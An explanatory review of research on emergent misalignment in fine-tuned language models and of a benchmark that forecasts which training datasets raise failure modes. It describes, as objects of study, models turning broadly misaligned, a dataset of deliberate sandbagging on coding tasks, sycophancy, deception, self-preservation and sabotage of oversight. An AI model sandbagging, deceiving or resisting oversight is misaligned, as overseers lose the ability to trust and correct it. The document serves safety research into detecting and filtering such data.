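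Other cases are harder to attribute to the judge. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers to real chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser extent. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Evans about a model trained on innocuous facts that matched Hitler's tastes, such as a favourite soup and composer. The model began to identify itself as Hitler, although no single fact would have worried a person checking the data.

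### Would "bad data causes bad behaviour" have forecast this?

With hindsight, the original finding can look like common sense. The table sets the simple rule against the results.

| Training data | Forecast from the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned | GPT-4o: about 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Secure code | Not misaligned | No misalignment |
| Insecure code for educational use | Unclear | No misalignment |
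| Wrong advice in eight domains | Misaligned | Broadly misaligned in every domain |
| Correct advice in the same domains | Not misaligned | No broad misalignment |
| Upvoted chemistry answers | Not misaligned | Broadly misaligned, less than with downvoted answers |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | Not misaligned | GPT-4.1: 15.9%; Llama-3.1-8B: 5.88% |
| Harmless scatological answers | Not misaligned | Llama-3.1-8B: 4.52% |

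The rule predicts well when the choice is between wrong and correct answers to the same questions, but badly on harmless data. Another weakness is that a forecaster can call the educational dataset bad because the code is insecure, or good because the request is legitimate, and so claim to be right whatever the result. Likewise, after seeing Woodruff's result, a defender of the rule could decide that a taste for bad music had always counted as "bad data".

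Even the successful predictions in the table look somewhat better than they were, because "bad behaviour" is too vague to identify which behaviour was predicted. The most natural forecast from training on insecure code is more insecure code, whereas the surprising result was the advice about sleeping pills.

The rule also doesn't give rates, and evidence is mixed on whether worse data causes worse behaviour. Turner and colleagues wrote a more extreme version of their medical dataset, with advice such as telling someone short of iron to eat a rusty nail, and it caused significantly more misalignment. But Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because their judge classed absurd answers as incoherent, and the obviously wrong data produced more of them.

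Whether the rule failed on harmless data also depends on the definition of "misaligned". If it means any misalignment rate above zero, the rule was wrong about both Llama models. If it means a higher rate than harmless fine-tuning normally produces, those two results are part of the baseline, and an insecure-code model at 4.01% might not count as misaligned either.

Woodruff came closer to a real forecast than the rule does. He had an idea about which traits go together, used it to pick a dataset that nobody would have flagged, and then ran the training. But he didn't state an expected rate in advance, so his success counts only as getting the direction right.

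### The objection about selected questions

A reader commenting on Turner and colleagues' work argued that the replications had been overstated. The 20% figure for GPT-4o came from eight questions that the original team had selected by a process they didn't describe. On the 48 questions they had preregistered, the commenter put the rate at 5.7%, against 5.2% for the jailbroken model. The replications with much higher rates had used training data that resembled the test, since both consisted of people asking for open-ended advice in plain English. On this view, there was good evidence for weak spillover from code to conversation and strong spillover from one kind of advice to another, but not for strong spillover between very different domains.

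Soligo replied that this was partly a dispute about definitions. Her team counted subjects as domains, and recommending the wrong vitamin seemed to them far removed from suggesting murdering one's husband. She also pointed to OpenAI's finding that training on cheating in code increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

Wang and colleagues' results are a fairly good answer to the complaint about selection. They used 44 of the original team's questions, with a stricter judge, and still found broad misalignment. The results are only a partial answer to the complaint about resemblance, since about 60% of those questions concern health, dangerous activities, unethical ways to get something, or the troubles of a vulnerable user, which gives a model that has learned to give bad advice plenty of opportunity to do so.

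Later experiments tested resemblance directly and largely supported the commenter. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets to switch between advice and code while keeping the content the same. Misalignment was lower in code form for every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average. They also measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training data, using the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of answers to a single prompt, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

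*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect and found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A difference in response length accounted for most of the almost immediate recovery that a misaligned model appeared to make after a handful of good examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The effect is real, and the commenter mostly doubts its size. A forecaster who relied on the headline figures and predicted 20% or 40% for a new dataset would often be far too high, particularly if the test questions looked nothing like the training data.

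### Why a broad lesson might be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice learns something broader, which is odd because giving bad advice only on medical questions would also fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues propose that the broad solution is easier for training to find.

The narrow solution requires the model to learn both to give bad advice and to recognise when to do it, while the general solution requires only the first. A dataset made up entirely of medical questions doesn't penalise the model for behaving badly elsewhere, so training doesn't push it to learn the restriction. Zhang and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the general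 solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training data, meaning it predicts that data better. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans offered a similar hypothesis that the training encourages malicious behaviour in one area, with no offsetting pressure to stay aligned in the others.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution, training a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times with different learning rate schedules. They searched for a run that had learned the data at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful example, and the apparent exceptions shrank as they collected more answers. This fits the account, though they tested only one model and dataset this way, and the runs may all have ended up at the same solution.

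Some evidence suggests that bad datasets do not all lead to a single broad solution. Researchers often look for such a solution by finding the direction in which a model's internal activity shifts when it becomes misaligned, then comparing the directions from different datasets. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For one model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

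The account supports a default forecast that a flaw shared by all the training examples will spread unless something in the data holds it back. It also suggests that adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects should help, which a developer could test. But it doesn't predict which broad lesson a new dataset will teach. The recorder solos, for example, could have taught the model to "have unusual tastes", which is also a broad lesson but a harmless one. The account also doesn't explain why the same content does about half as much damage when it is written as code.

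To forecast from it, someone would need to know before training how easy each candidate lesson is for that particular model to learn. Soligo and colleagues compared the solutions after training on them, which is too late for a forecast.

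## AlignmentForecastBench: how the outcomes are decided

Researchers studying emergent misalignment mostly trained a model first and interpreted the result afterwards. AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in September 2026, turns similar experiments into more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question pairs one of 17 models with one of 32 fine-tuning datasets and one of 16 failure modes. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning that model on that dataset will meaningfully increase that failure mode. Each answer is yes or no, so the answers depend heavily on how the researchers define "meaningfully".

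### The training data

The datasets fall into three families:

| Family | Datasets | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 10 | One kind of bad behaviour in one subject |
| Harmless question-and-answer | 6 | Checked factual answers in one subject |
| Real corpora | 16 | Public training conversations, with 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% flawed examples mixed in |

The targeted datasets include the sycophantic business advice described earlier, medical answers with invented statistics, and finance answers that give confident predictions without caveats. Another contains examples of sandbagging, in which the assistant plays down its coding ability and deliberately gives thin solutions. GPT-4o drafted the responses, and GPT-5 confirmed that each one contained the intended flaw. A further check kept only responses that a suspicious safety reviewer would probably not flag. This makes the benchmark more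 useful, because forecasts aren't needed to reject data that an ordinary content filter would catch.

The harmless datasets cover astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. GPT-5.4 drafted about 1,200 question-and-answer pairs on each subject, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and the researchers kept the first 1,000 that passed. They also used these datasets to set the threshold for a "yes".

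The third family starts from Dolci and UltraChat, two public collections of conversations for training assistants. The researchers mixed overconfident or hallucinated answers into Dolci, including one version with 25% of each, and sycophantic answers into UltraChat. Each collection also has three versions with nothing added. These are samples of what developers already train on, so they aren't certified as harmless.

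The datasets target only ten of the sixteen failure modes. The other six include self-preservation and encouraging a user's delusions, and a "yes" on one of them means some other flaw has spread. A "yes" for sycophancy after training on sycophantic business advice is less surprising, because the model has only carried one habit over to new subjects. For GPT-4.1, Chen and colleagues found that each targeted dataset increased its own failure mode most and also increased others. The benchmark therefore mixes fairly easy questions with harder ones.

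### The quiz

Each failure mode has its own quiz of 200 multiple-choice questions, and the model answers each question 20 times. Every question describes a realistic situation and offers four responses, exactly one of which shows the failure mode. That response is placed at random, so a tendency to pick "A" doesn't raise or lower the model's score. The model's misaligned rate is the average share of its answers that show the failure mode. The model takes each quiz before and after training, giving 4,000 answers each time.

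GPT-4o wrote the questions in batches of 500, and GPT-5.4 rejected any that were ambiguous, malformed or unrealistic. Three strong models then answered each remaining question ten times. If any of the three chose the misaligned response more than 20% of the time, the researchers discarded the question.

This filter protects against questions where the "wrong" answer is arguably right. It also means that a strong model can usually spot and avoid the misaligned response. The target models start with misaligned rates of only about 3%. A model that became deceptive in subtler ways might still do well on the quiz.

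The researchers also switched off reasoning, the step-by-step text that some models write before answering, wherever a model allowed it. This choice can greatly affect the results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which is also one of the benchmark's models, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with harmful answers. He then tested whether the model would turn down chances to expand its own resources or influence. With reasoning off, the model trained on 75% harmful answers turned down these chances 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct answers. With reasoning on, the same two models differed by 1.2 points, which is within the noise.

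A "yes" in AlignmentForecastBench therefore describes a model that answers immediately. The same model might show little or no change if it reasoned first.

### The significance test

The outcome is "yes" only if the rise in the misaligned rate passes two checks. The first is a one-sided paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether the rise is consistent across questions.

The test compares the model's score on each question before and after training. It ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the rises. Suppose the scores on five questions changed by +25, +20, +15, +10 and −5 points. The fall is the smallest change, so it has rank 1, and the rises have ranks 2 to 5, which add up to 14. If training had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall, giving 32 equally likely patterns. Two of them produce a total of 14 or more, so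 the probability of a total this high by chance is 2/32, or 6.25%. The benchmark requires a probability below 5%, so this example fails.

Pairing the scores controls for differences in question difficulty, and ranking the changes stops a few questions from dominating the result. A single question that goes from 0% to 100% misaligned raises the average over 200 questions by half a percentage point, but in the ranking it counts as just one large rise. The test is one-sided because only increases count, so a dataset that makes a model more honest gets the same "no" as one that has no effect.

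The test compares two particular models, so a significant result shows that this fine-tuned model differs from the original on questions of this kind, but not that retraining on the same data would give the same result. Kaplan's repeat runs are somewhat reassuring. When he retrained with a different random seed, which changes the random choices made during training, the drop on the self-interest questions went from 1.2 to 2.3 points at 75% harmful data and from 12.1 to 12.4 points at 100%. These differences are small compared with a large effect, but a one-point difference could change the label when the whole rise is about one point.

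### The floor for benign drift

Testing only for significance would produce too many positives. With 200 questions, a rise of about half a percentage point can be significant, and harmless fine-tuning can easily cause a shift that small. The second check therefore requires the rise to exceed a floor based on the model's benign drift.

For each model, the researchers fine-tune on the six harmless datasets and measure how much each failure mode changes. They then calculate

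> Floor = mean drift + K × standard deviation of the drift

separately for each combination of model and failure mode.

In an invented example, a model's misaligned rate for deception rises from 4.0% to 6.5%, and the rise passes the Wilcoxon test. In the six harmless runs, the same rate rose by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With K = 3, the floor is 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.7 points. The model's rise of 2.5 points is above the floor, so the label is "yes".

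If the harmless runs had varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the floor would be 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.9 points and the label would be "no", even though the fine-tuned model would be just as deceptive as before.

So the label records whether the change was unusual for that model, not how much harm the dataset does. A very stable model can get a "yes" for a rise of less than a point, while an erratic one gets a "no" for a rise several times as large. Rises of 2 points and 40 points can both get a "yes". A developer deciding whether to use a dataset would probably also want to know the size of the rise.

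The value of K depends on the model. The researchers divide the six harmless datasets into two groups of three, in all 20 possible ways. They calculate the floor from one group and count how often the other group would produce a false "yes". They then choose the smallest K, from a list of values between 0.1 and 16, that keeps this false-positive rate at or below 5% on average. In a stricter check, where they chose K again without the data used to test it, the rate was 0.76%.

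That is a low rate, but six runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the drift follows a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.4 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.98. The same model could therefore produce both versions of the invented case, and the label would depend on which harmless datasets the researchers happened to use.

The floor also makes forecasting harder for a reason that has little to do with understanding training. Chen and colleagues explain the rule to the forecasting language models and tell them the misaligned rate before training, but not the floor. A forecaster who correctly predicted a rise to 6.5% in the invented case still wouldn't know whether the answer was "yes". The researchers defend this choice by saying that finding the floor takes six fine-tuning runs, and forecasting is supposed to avoid such runs.

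### Why each model needs its own floor

Models react very differently to training on harmless data, so a single threshold would not suit them all. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples and measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. The researchers also translated the examples into eight other languages and repeated the training in each.

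Compliance with unsafe requests often doubled in Gemma-3-1B. In Qwen3-0.6B it fell after training in every language except Chinese, though the researchers suspect that this model had got worse in general. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed on English requests after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many unsafe Portuguese requests as before. A single threshold would be too low for some of these models and higher than necessary for others.

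The Portuguese result also suggests a weakness in the benchmark's floor. If drift depends on the form of the harmless data as well as on the model, six sets of factual questions and answers may not show how much a model would drift after training on ordinary chat. UltraChat is ordinary chat, and the share of "yes" labels in the UltraChat datasets rises only slightly as the proportion of sycophantic examples goes from 0% to 50%. This suggests that many of those labels have more to do with UltraChat itself than with the planted sycophancy. UltraChat may contain harmful patterns that nobody planted, or it may just cause more drift than the factual datasets do, and we can't tell which from the floor.

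Kaplan instead accounts for drift by comparing the model trained on harmful medical advice with the same model trained on correct answers to the same questions. Both get the same amount of training, so the difference between them should come from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning in general.

In his tests with reasoning on, the original Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct advice refused 79%, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%. The comparison with the correct-advice version matters because about 8 of the 25 points between the original and the harmful-advice version also appeared after harmless training. With only 35 requests in the test, those 8 points could be noise. On the self-interest questions, training on correct advice barely changed the model, which is a reason to set a separate floor for each failure mode, as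 Chen and colleagues do.

A matched comparison seems better where it is available, because it controls for the subject and style of the data, but it requires a harmless counterpart for every suspicious dataset. Correct answers to the same medical questions already existed, but for the financial advice Kaplan had another model write 6,000 prudent answers. The benchmark's floor requires only six harmless runs per model, however many datasets the researchers test. For the sycophantic versions of UltraChat, the versions with nothing added could serve as the counterparts.

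Kaplan also reports the smallest change that his test would detect 80% of the time. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and about 8 points in a comparison with reasoning off. Readers can therefore tell how much harm he might have missed when he reports "no change". They can't tell this from a bare "no" in AlignmentForecastBench, which could mean that nothing happened or that a substantial rise fell just below a high floor.

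### How stable the labels are

Chen and colleagues checked whether small effects were distorting the results. Outside the harmless datasets, 15% of the positive labels came from rises of less than one percentage point. Rises that small may not matter much in practice, but they make up only 4 of the 95 positives in the part of the benchmark used for scoring. Requiring a rise of at least one or two points, or dropping the small positives altogether, left the best forecaster's scores about the same or slightly better.

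The researchers also simulated asking each question more or fewer times. With 5 answers per question instead of 20, 19.5% of the scored cases would be positive, compared with 22.9% with 80 answers. If they collected 20 new answers per question, about 2% of all labels and about 6% of positive labels would change. The four smallest positives changed more often, in 32% of the simulations, but they never changed with 80 answers per question.

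So the number of answers is not a serious problem. However, the simulation held the trained models, questions and floors fixed, and those may be larger sources of error.

The harmless health dataset is used both to set the floors and to score forecasters, which creates a small leak between the two. When the researchers recalculated the floors without it, 8 labels changed, all from "no" to "yes". These were only 1.9% of the scored cases, and the change made almost no difference to the best forecaster's ranking of them. But it would raise the number of positives from 95 to 103, a noticeable increase from removing one of six harmless datasets.

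### The cases used for scoring

Only 426 of the 5,000 or so questions count towards a forecaster's score, and the answer to 95 of them is "yes". Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets, and scored forecasters only on questions where both the model and the dataset were held out. They chose these questions to imitate a developer who has fine-tuning results from older models and wants to predict what a new dataset will do to a stronger one.

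The researchers ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. The five held-out models, Qwen3.6-27B, Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, score from roughly 24 to 37, and the other twelve score from 9 to 23. The weakest held-out model, whose score is an estimate, is therefore only slightly ahead of the strongest of the twelve. All the held-out models except DeepSeek-V3.1, which is from a new family, have a close relative among the twelve, such as GPT-4.1-mini for GPT-4.1.

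The lack of variety in the datasets is a bigger limitation. Six of the nine held-out datasets are versions of UltraChat, three with sycophantic examples added and three without. The others are the sycophantic business advice, the sandbagging in coding and the harmless health answers. Of the five datasets with a planted flaw, four contain sycophancy and one contains sandbagging. A forecaster could score well on this test and still be poor at judging a dataset full of invented medical statistics or requests for more power.

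The 426 cases also come from just 27 training runs, so they are far from independent. Each run supplies 15 or 16 cases, one for each failure mode the researchers could measure. (For some models, the provider's content filter blocked the questions about dangerous requests.)

A forecaster's score also depends on which runs end up in the test. Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the training labels was associated with each part of a question. The failure mode accounted for 8%, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% reflected the particular combination of model and dataset, along with noise in the labels. When they redrew the held-out models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC of their best forecaster ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

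All sixteen failure modes also appear in the training cases, so a forecaster can learn each one's base rate in advance. That is legitimate knowledge, and a developer would have it for any behaviour somebody had already measured. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a forecaster would recognise the danger of a behaviour it had no record of. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by withholding some failure modes during training.

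## AlignmentForecastBench: which forecasters did well, and whether their forecasts helped

Frontier language models did poorly on the benchmark's 426 scored cases when Chen and colleagues asked them for a probability. The best forecaster was a short formula that takes a language model's assessment of the dataset as one input. The researchers also used forecasts to clean training data before fine-tuning, and the effects were small and mixed.

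### Asking language models for a probability

Every prompted forecaster received the same briefing. It contained a definition of the failure mode with ten sample quiz questions, 100 examples from the dataset, the rule for the outcome label, and a description of the target model, including its rates of misalignment before training. The forecaster replied with a single number.

The researchers tried 17 frontier models this way. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.653, where 0.5 is chance, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest. On balanced accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0%, both close to chance. The researchers also varied how many examples from the dataset GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 saw, using 50, 100, 200 or 350. Both models had their best Brier scores at 100, so showing them more than that didn't help.

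These scores are surprisingly low, given how well AI systems now forecast many other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers questions about world events and economic data. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. This comparison relies on extrapolation, because the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024. The institute suggests that language models have an advantage on questions that require looking up data and establishing base rates. The prompted models in Chen and colleagues' test couldn't do that, because their briefing left out how often each failure mode had appeared after earlier training runs. No people took the test, so we don't know whether human experts would have done better.

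The researchers also asked each target model to forecast its own changes, to test whether it had privileged knowledge of how training would alter it. The AUROC was 0.448, a little below chance. This is only weak evidence against such knowledge, because the target models are less capable than the frontier forecasters and may just be worse at forecasting.

### Learning from earlier outcomes

One way to give a forecaster experience is to fine-tune it on past cases, as Chen and colleagues did with Inkling, an open model from the company Thinking Machines. Training it on the outcome labels alone raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it instead on written reasoning that led to good forecasts resulted in an AUROC of 0.542.

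That doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task. To collect the reasoning, the researchers had Inkling attempt each training case up to 20 times and kept its best attempt if the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. Inkling usually gave low probabilities, so it produced an acceptable attempt for 87% of the cases where the behaviour didn't appear but only 34% of the cases where it did. The cases where it did appear made up 12% of the resulting training set, about half their natural share. A model trained on such a set will tend to forecast too low, however good its reasoning is.

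Another approach, weak-model transfer, gives a prompted forecaster a table of results from weaker models trained on the same dataset. For each weaker model, the table lists the misaligned rate before and after training and whether the change counted as a "yes". Three frontier models had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64 without the table and 0.72 to 0.76 with it. The first weaker model in the table accounted for most of the gain, and including more than about seven models made the forecasts slightly worse. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit from one fine-tuning run on a small model.

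The benchmark's two majority votes don't need a language model. One forecasts the most common result among the twelve weaker models for the same dataset and failure mode. The other forecasts "yes" if the failure mode appeared in most of the earlier runs, whatever the dataset. Since only about a quarter of the training cases were positive, this second vote will be "no" for most failure modes. Chen and colleagues' method beat both votes and weak-model transfer on all three of their measures, even though weak-model transfer and the first majority vote could use real results from the datasets in the test.

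### How the decomposed forecaster works

Chen and colleagues call their method the decomposed forecaster because it splits the forecast into separate estimates and then combines them.

In the first stage, GPT-5 audits the dataset. It can search the 1,000 examples and draw random samples, and it typically looks at 100 to 200. It isn't told which model will train on the data or which failure mode is in question. It writes a report of at most 200 words on any bad patterns, how common they are, and whether they appear only after some trigger. For the sycophantic business advice, GPT-5 estimated that 98–100% of the answers reflexively agreed with the user and that about 60–70% gave hedged approval to risky or ethically dubious tactics, such as firing the most expensive staff first.

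In the second stage, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report, a few raw examples and the definition of one failure mode, then rates the data from 0 to 100 on four qualities. The method uses only the coherence rating, which measures how deliberate and competent the bad behaviour looks, as opposed to random error. The researchers average five ratings to reduce noise.

The reader repeats this for every failure mode. The dataset's highest coherence score becomes a separate input, called broad spillover, on the theory that data teaching one kind of misbehaviour very coherently tends to cause other kinds too. The correlation between this score and the number of failure modes that later appeared was 0.79.

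The last stage adds two numbers that don't come from the dataset. One is the failure mode's base rate across earlier training runs, and the other is the target model's misaligned rate before training. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability, combines all four:

> z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × broad spillover − 0.19 × prior rate
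>
> Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each input is in standard deviations above or below its average in the training cases. If all four are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If the dataset is one standard deviation worse than average on both coherence and broad spillover, the forecast rises to 48%. If the failure mode's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71%.

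The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple formula, because the forecaster has to handle models stronger than any it learned from. They made the choice by repeatedly leaving out one of the weaker models and forecasting its results from the others. On validation cases, which involved only the weaker models, more flexible methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. As the researchers had anticipated, logistic regression did better on the stronger test models, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the more flexible methods.

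The final version has an AUROC of 0.801, a Brier score of 0.134 and a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. It is fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for frontier models that received only the briefing.

A balanced accuracy of 69.7% would still mean many false alarms in practice. At the test set's natural rate, about 22 of every 100 cases would be positive. If the forecaster is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, it would catch 15 or 16 of those 22 and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 78, so roughly three in five warnings would be wrong.

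### The Brier scores in proportion

Always forecasting 22.3%, the positive rate in the test set, would give a Brier score of 0.173, which is the table's reference for skill. Always forecasting 24.6%, the rate in the training cases, would give 0.174, so knowing the test set's exact rate beforehand hardly matters here.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 22.3% | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0% |
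| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| Inkling before fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 | −10% |
| Inkling trained on reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 | −2% |
| Inkling trained on labels | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| Failure mode's base rate only | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |

The decomposed forecaster's skill of 23% is real but modest. A forecaster could get about half of that improvement by knowing each failure mode's base rate, without looking at the dataset.

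The researchers added the decomposed forecaster's four inputs to GPT-5.6 Sol's briefing and let it combine them in its own way. It ranked the cases almost as well as the decomposed forecaster's formula did, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that they scored worse than giving every case the same probability. A developer could still use its ranking, but shouldn't take a stated "40%" literally.

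Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't receive the floors for benign drift. The logistic regression didn't either, but it was trained on more than 2,000 labels that already reflected them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry but haven't tested how much it matters. If it is the main problem, adjusting GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities with the training cases should fix most of it.

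### Which signals carry the result

To measure what each input contributes, the researchers removed inputs and refitted the formula. They used slightly less training data for these fits, so the formula with all inputs scores 0.797 here instead of 0.801.

| Inputs | All cases | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and prior rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
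| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| All except coherence | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

The figures are AUROCs. The last two columns compare only cases that share a failure mode, or only cases that share a dataset.

The base rate matters most. Without it, the AUROC across all cases falls to 0.655. Removing either coherence or broad spillover makes the forecasts slightly better, if anything, because the two are highly correlated (0.97). Removing both lowers the AUROC to 0.736. Their correlation also explains why coherence has a negative weight in the formula. The regression gives broad spillover a large weight and uses coherence to correct it, so the negative weight doesn't mean that coherent misbehaviour is safer.

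Reading the dataset therefore adds about 0.06 to the AUROC and improves the Brier score from 0.148 to 0.134. The gain is larger within a failure mode, where the AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.79. However, part of that 0.79 may come from distinguishing between models rather than ranking datasets, since the version that never reads the data reaches 0.70 because the prior rate differs between models.

The auditor and reader help to identify dangerous datasets, but they don't help to predict which of the sixteen failure modes a given dataset will cause. For a given dataset, the base rates and the model's prior rate rank the failure modes just as well as the full forecaster does, so reading the data adds nothing. Predicting which failure modes will appear is the more interesting problem about spillover, and the benchmark's best method for it relies on past frequencies.

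The forecaster also distinguishes poorly between models. For a given dataset and failure mode, its forecasts can differ between models only because of the prior rate, and the effect of that rate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for cases that share a dataset. Chen and colleagues accept that they have mainly built an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is, and they say the clearest way to improve it is to find a better model-specific signal.

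More training cases would probably not help much, since performance levels off at about 1,000. More varied datasets might help, but the researchers varied only the number of cases.

### Filtering the training data

A forecast is more useful if it helps a developer repair a dataset instead of throwing it away. Chen and colleagues built a filter that works in rounds. In each round, a language model summarises the patterns in the data, and the forecaster estimates the risk of each failure mode. If a failure mode's risk exceeds the level for harmless data, another language model classifies the examples one at a time, using the forecast and its reasons, and drops those that show the behaviour. The process stops when no failure mode's risk exceeds that level.

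The researchers first checked whether the forecasts help the classifier, using 500 harmless examples, 250 examples of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagging in coding. Without the forecasts, the classifier found only 2% of the sandbagging examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad examples it flagged with the share of flagged examples that were bad, was 0.66, so it must have caught nearly all the sycophantic ones. The instructions had mentioned overconfident and sycophantic writing, so the researchers tried neutral wording, which raised the figures to 9% and 0.68. With the original wording and the forecasts, the classifier found 21% of the sandbagging examples and its F1 score was 0.75. The forecasts helped, but the classifier still missed about four in five sandbagging examples.

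The main trial used 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's own filter for fine-tuning data. The researchers made four versions:

- the original 1,000 conversations;
- a random half of them;
- the 891 left after the classifier filtered them without forecasts;
- the 756 left after it filtered them with forecasts.

They fine-tuned models on each version and measured the average rise in the misaligned rate across 15 failure modes. They counted any fall as zero, so noise alone can make this average positive. The version filtered with forecasts produced the smallest rise on all four models tested, although it tied with the classifier alone on Qwen3.5-9B.

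The random half was a poor control for this comparison, because it removed about twice as many examples as the forecast-based filter. The researchers added a better control that deleted 244 conversations at random, leaving 756, the same number as the filter left. The table gives the average rise in percentage points.

| Model | No filtering | Filtered with forecasts | 244 deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
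| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than deletion guided by the forecasts. A second, independent run of the forecaster's selection gave the same ordering. The researchers have no tested explanation for this.

We should be cautious about Qwen3.5-4B, which looks like the filter's clearest success. Deleting a random quarter of the data raised its misalignment by 2 percentage points, a larger change than the 1.1-point reduction from the filter. I see no obvious reason for random deletion to be harmful, so much of that increase may be luck in which conversations remained or in the training itself. The error bars on these averages don't include this kind of luck because they come from resampling the quiz questions. Several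 random deletions, each with its own training run, would show how large it is.

The gains were also very small on the other models: 0.26 points on Nemotron-3-Super, 0.11 on GPT-4.1 and 0.04 on Qwen3.5-9B. The unedited data contained little misalignment to remove, and Chen and colleagues note that the gains are about the size of the drift that their labelling rule was designed to ignore.

The filter did better in another test, where the researchers deliberately added bad data by replacing 10% of the dataset with sycophantic business advice. Filtering with forecasts reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron-3-Super, while deleting half the data at random didn't help. This is the best evidence that the filter works, but the classifier could already spot sycophancy without forecasts, and the result might be much weaker for sandbagging.

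### The Petri audit

The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, to test whether filtering also changed open-ended behaviour. In Petri, one language model converses with the target in a simulated setting, and another rates the transcript from 1 to 10 for how concerning the target's behaviour is. GPT-5.5 played both roles, and the targets were GPT-4.1 and the versions of it fine-tuned on each edited dataset. Each target had 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns.

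The original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered conversations added 0.13, and using those filtered with forecasts added 0.09. Filtering with the classifier alone added 0.12, and the random half added 0.21. The error bars for no filtering and forecast-based filtering overlap. After allowing for similar scores within each failure mode, the interval around 0.09 runs from −0.20 to 0.40, so the forecast-filtered data may have made the model slightly better or noticeably worse. The researchers claim an advantage for forecast-based filtering only over the random half.

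Shorter conversations showed no sign of a benefit either. With a limit of 10 turns, the unfiltered data added 0.26 and the filtered data 0.31, though the shorter audits had uneven coverage. Chen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a fine-tuned tendency may need sustained pressure to surface, which short conversations rarely create.

The audit is too weak a test to show that the forecasts improve quiz results without improving behaviour. It examined GPT-4.1, where filtering had lowered the quiz measure by only 0.11 points and random deletion had lowered it more. Even if quiz results carried over fully to behaviour, the audit would probably have missed the effect because its intervals were so wide. Auditing the models trained with 10% sycophantic advice would have been more informative, because their quiz results improved substantially.

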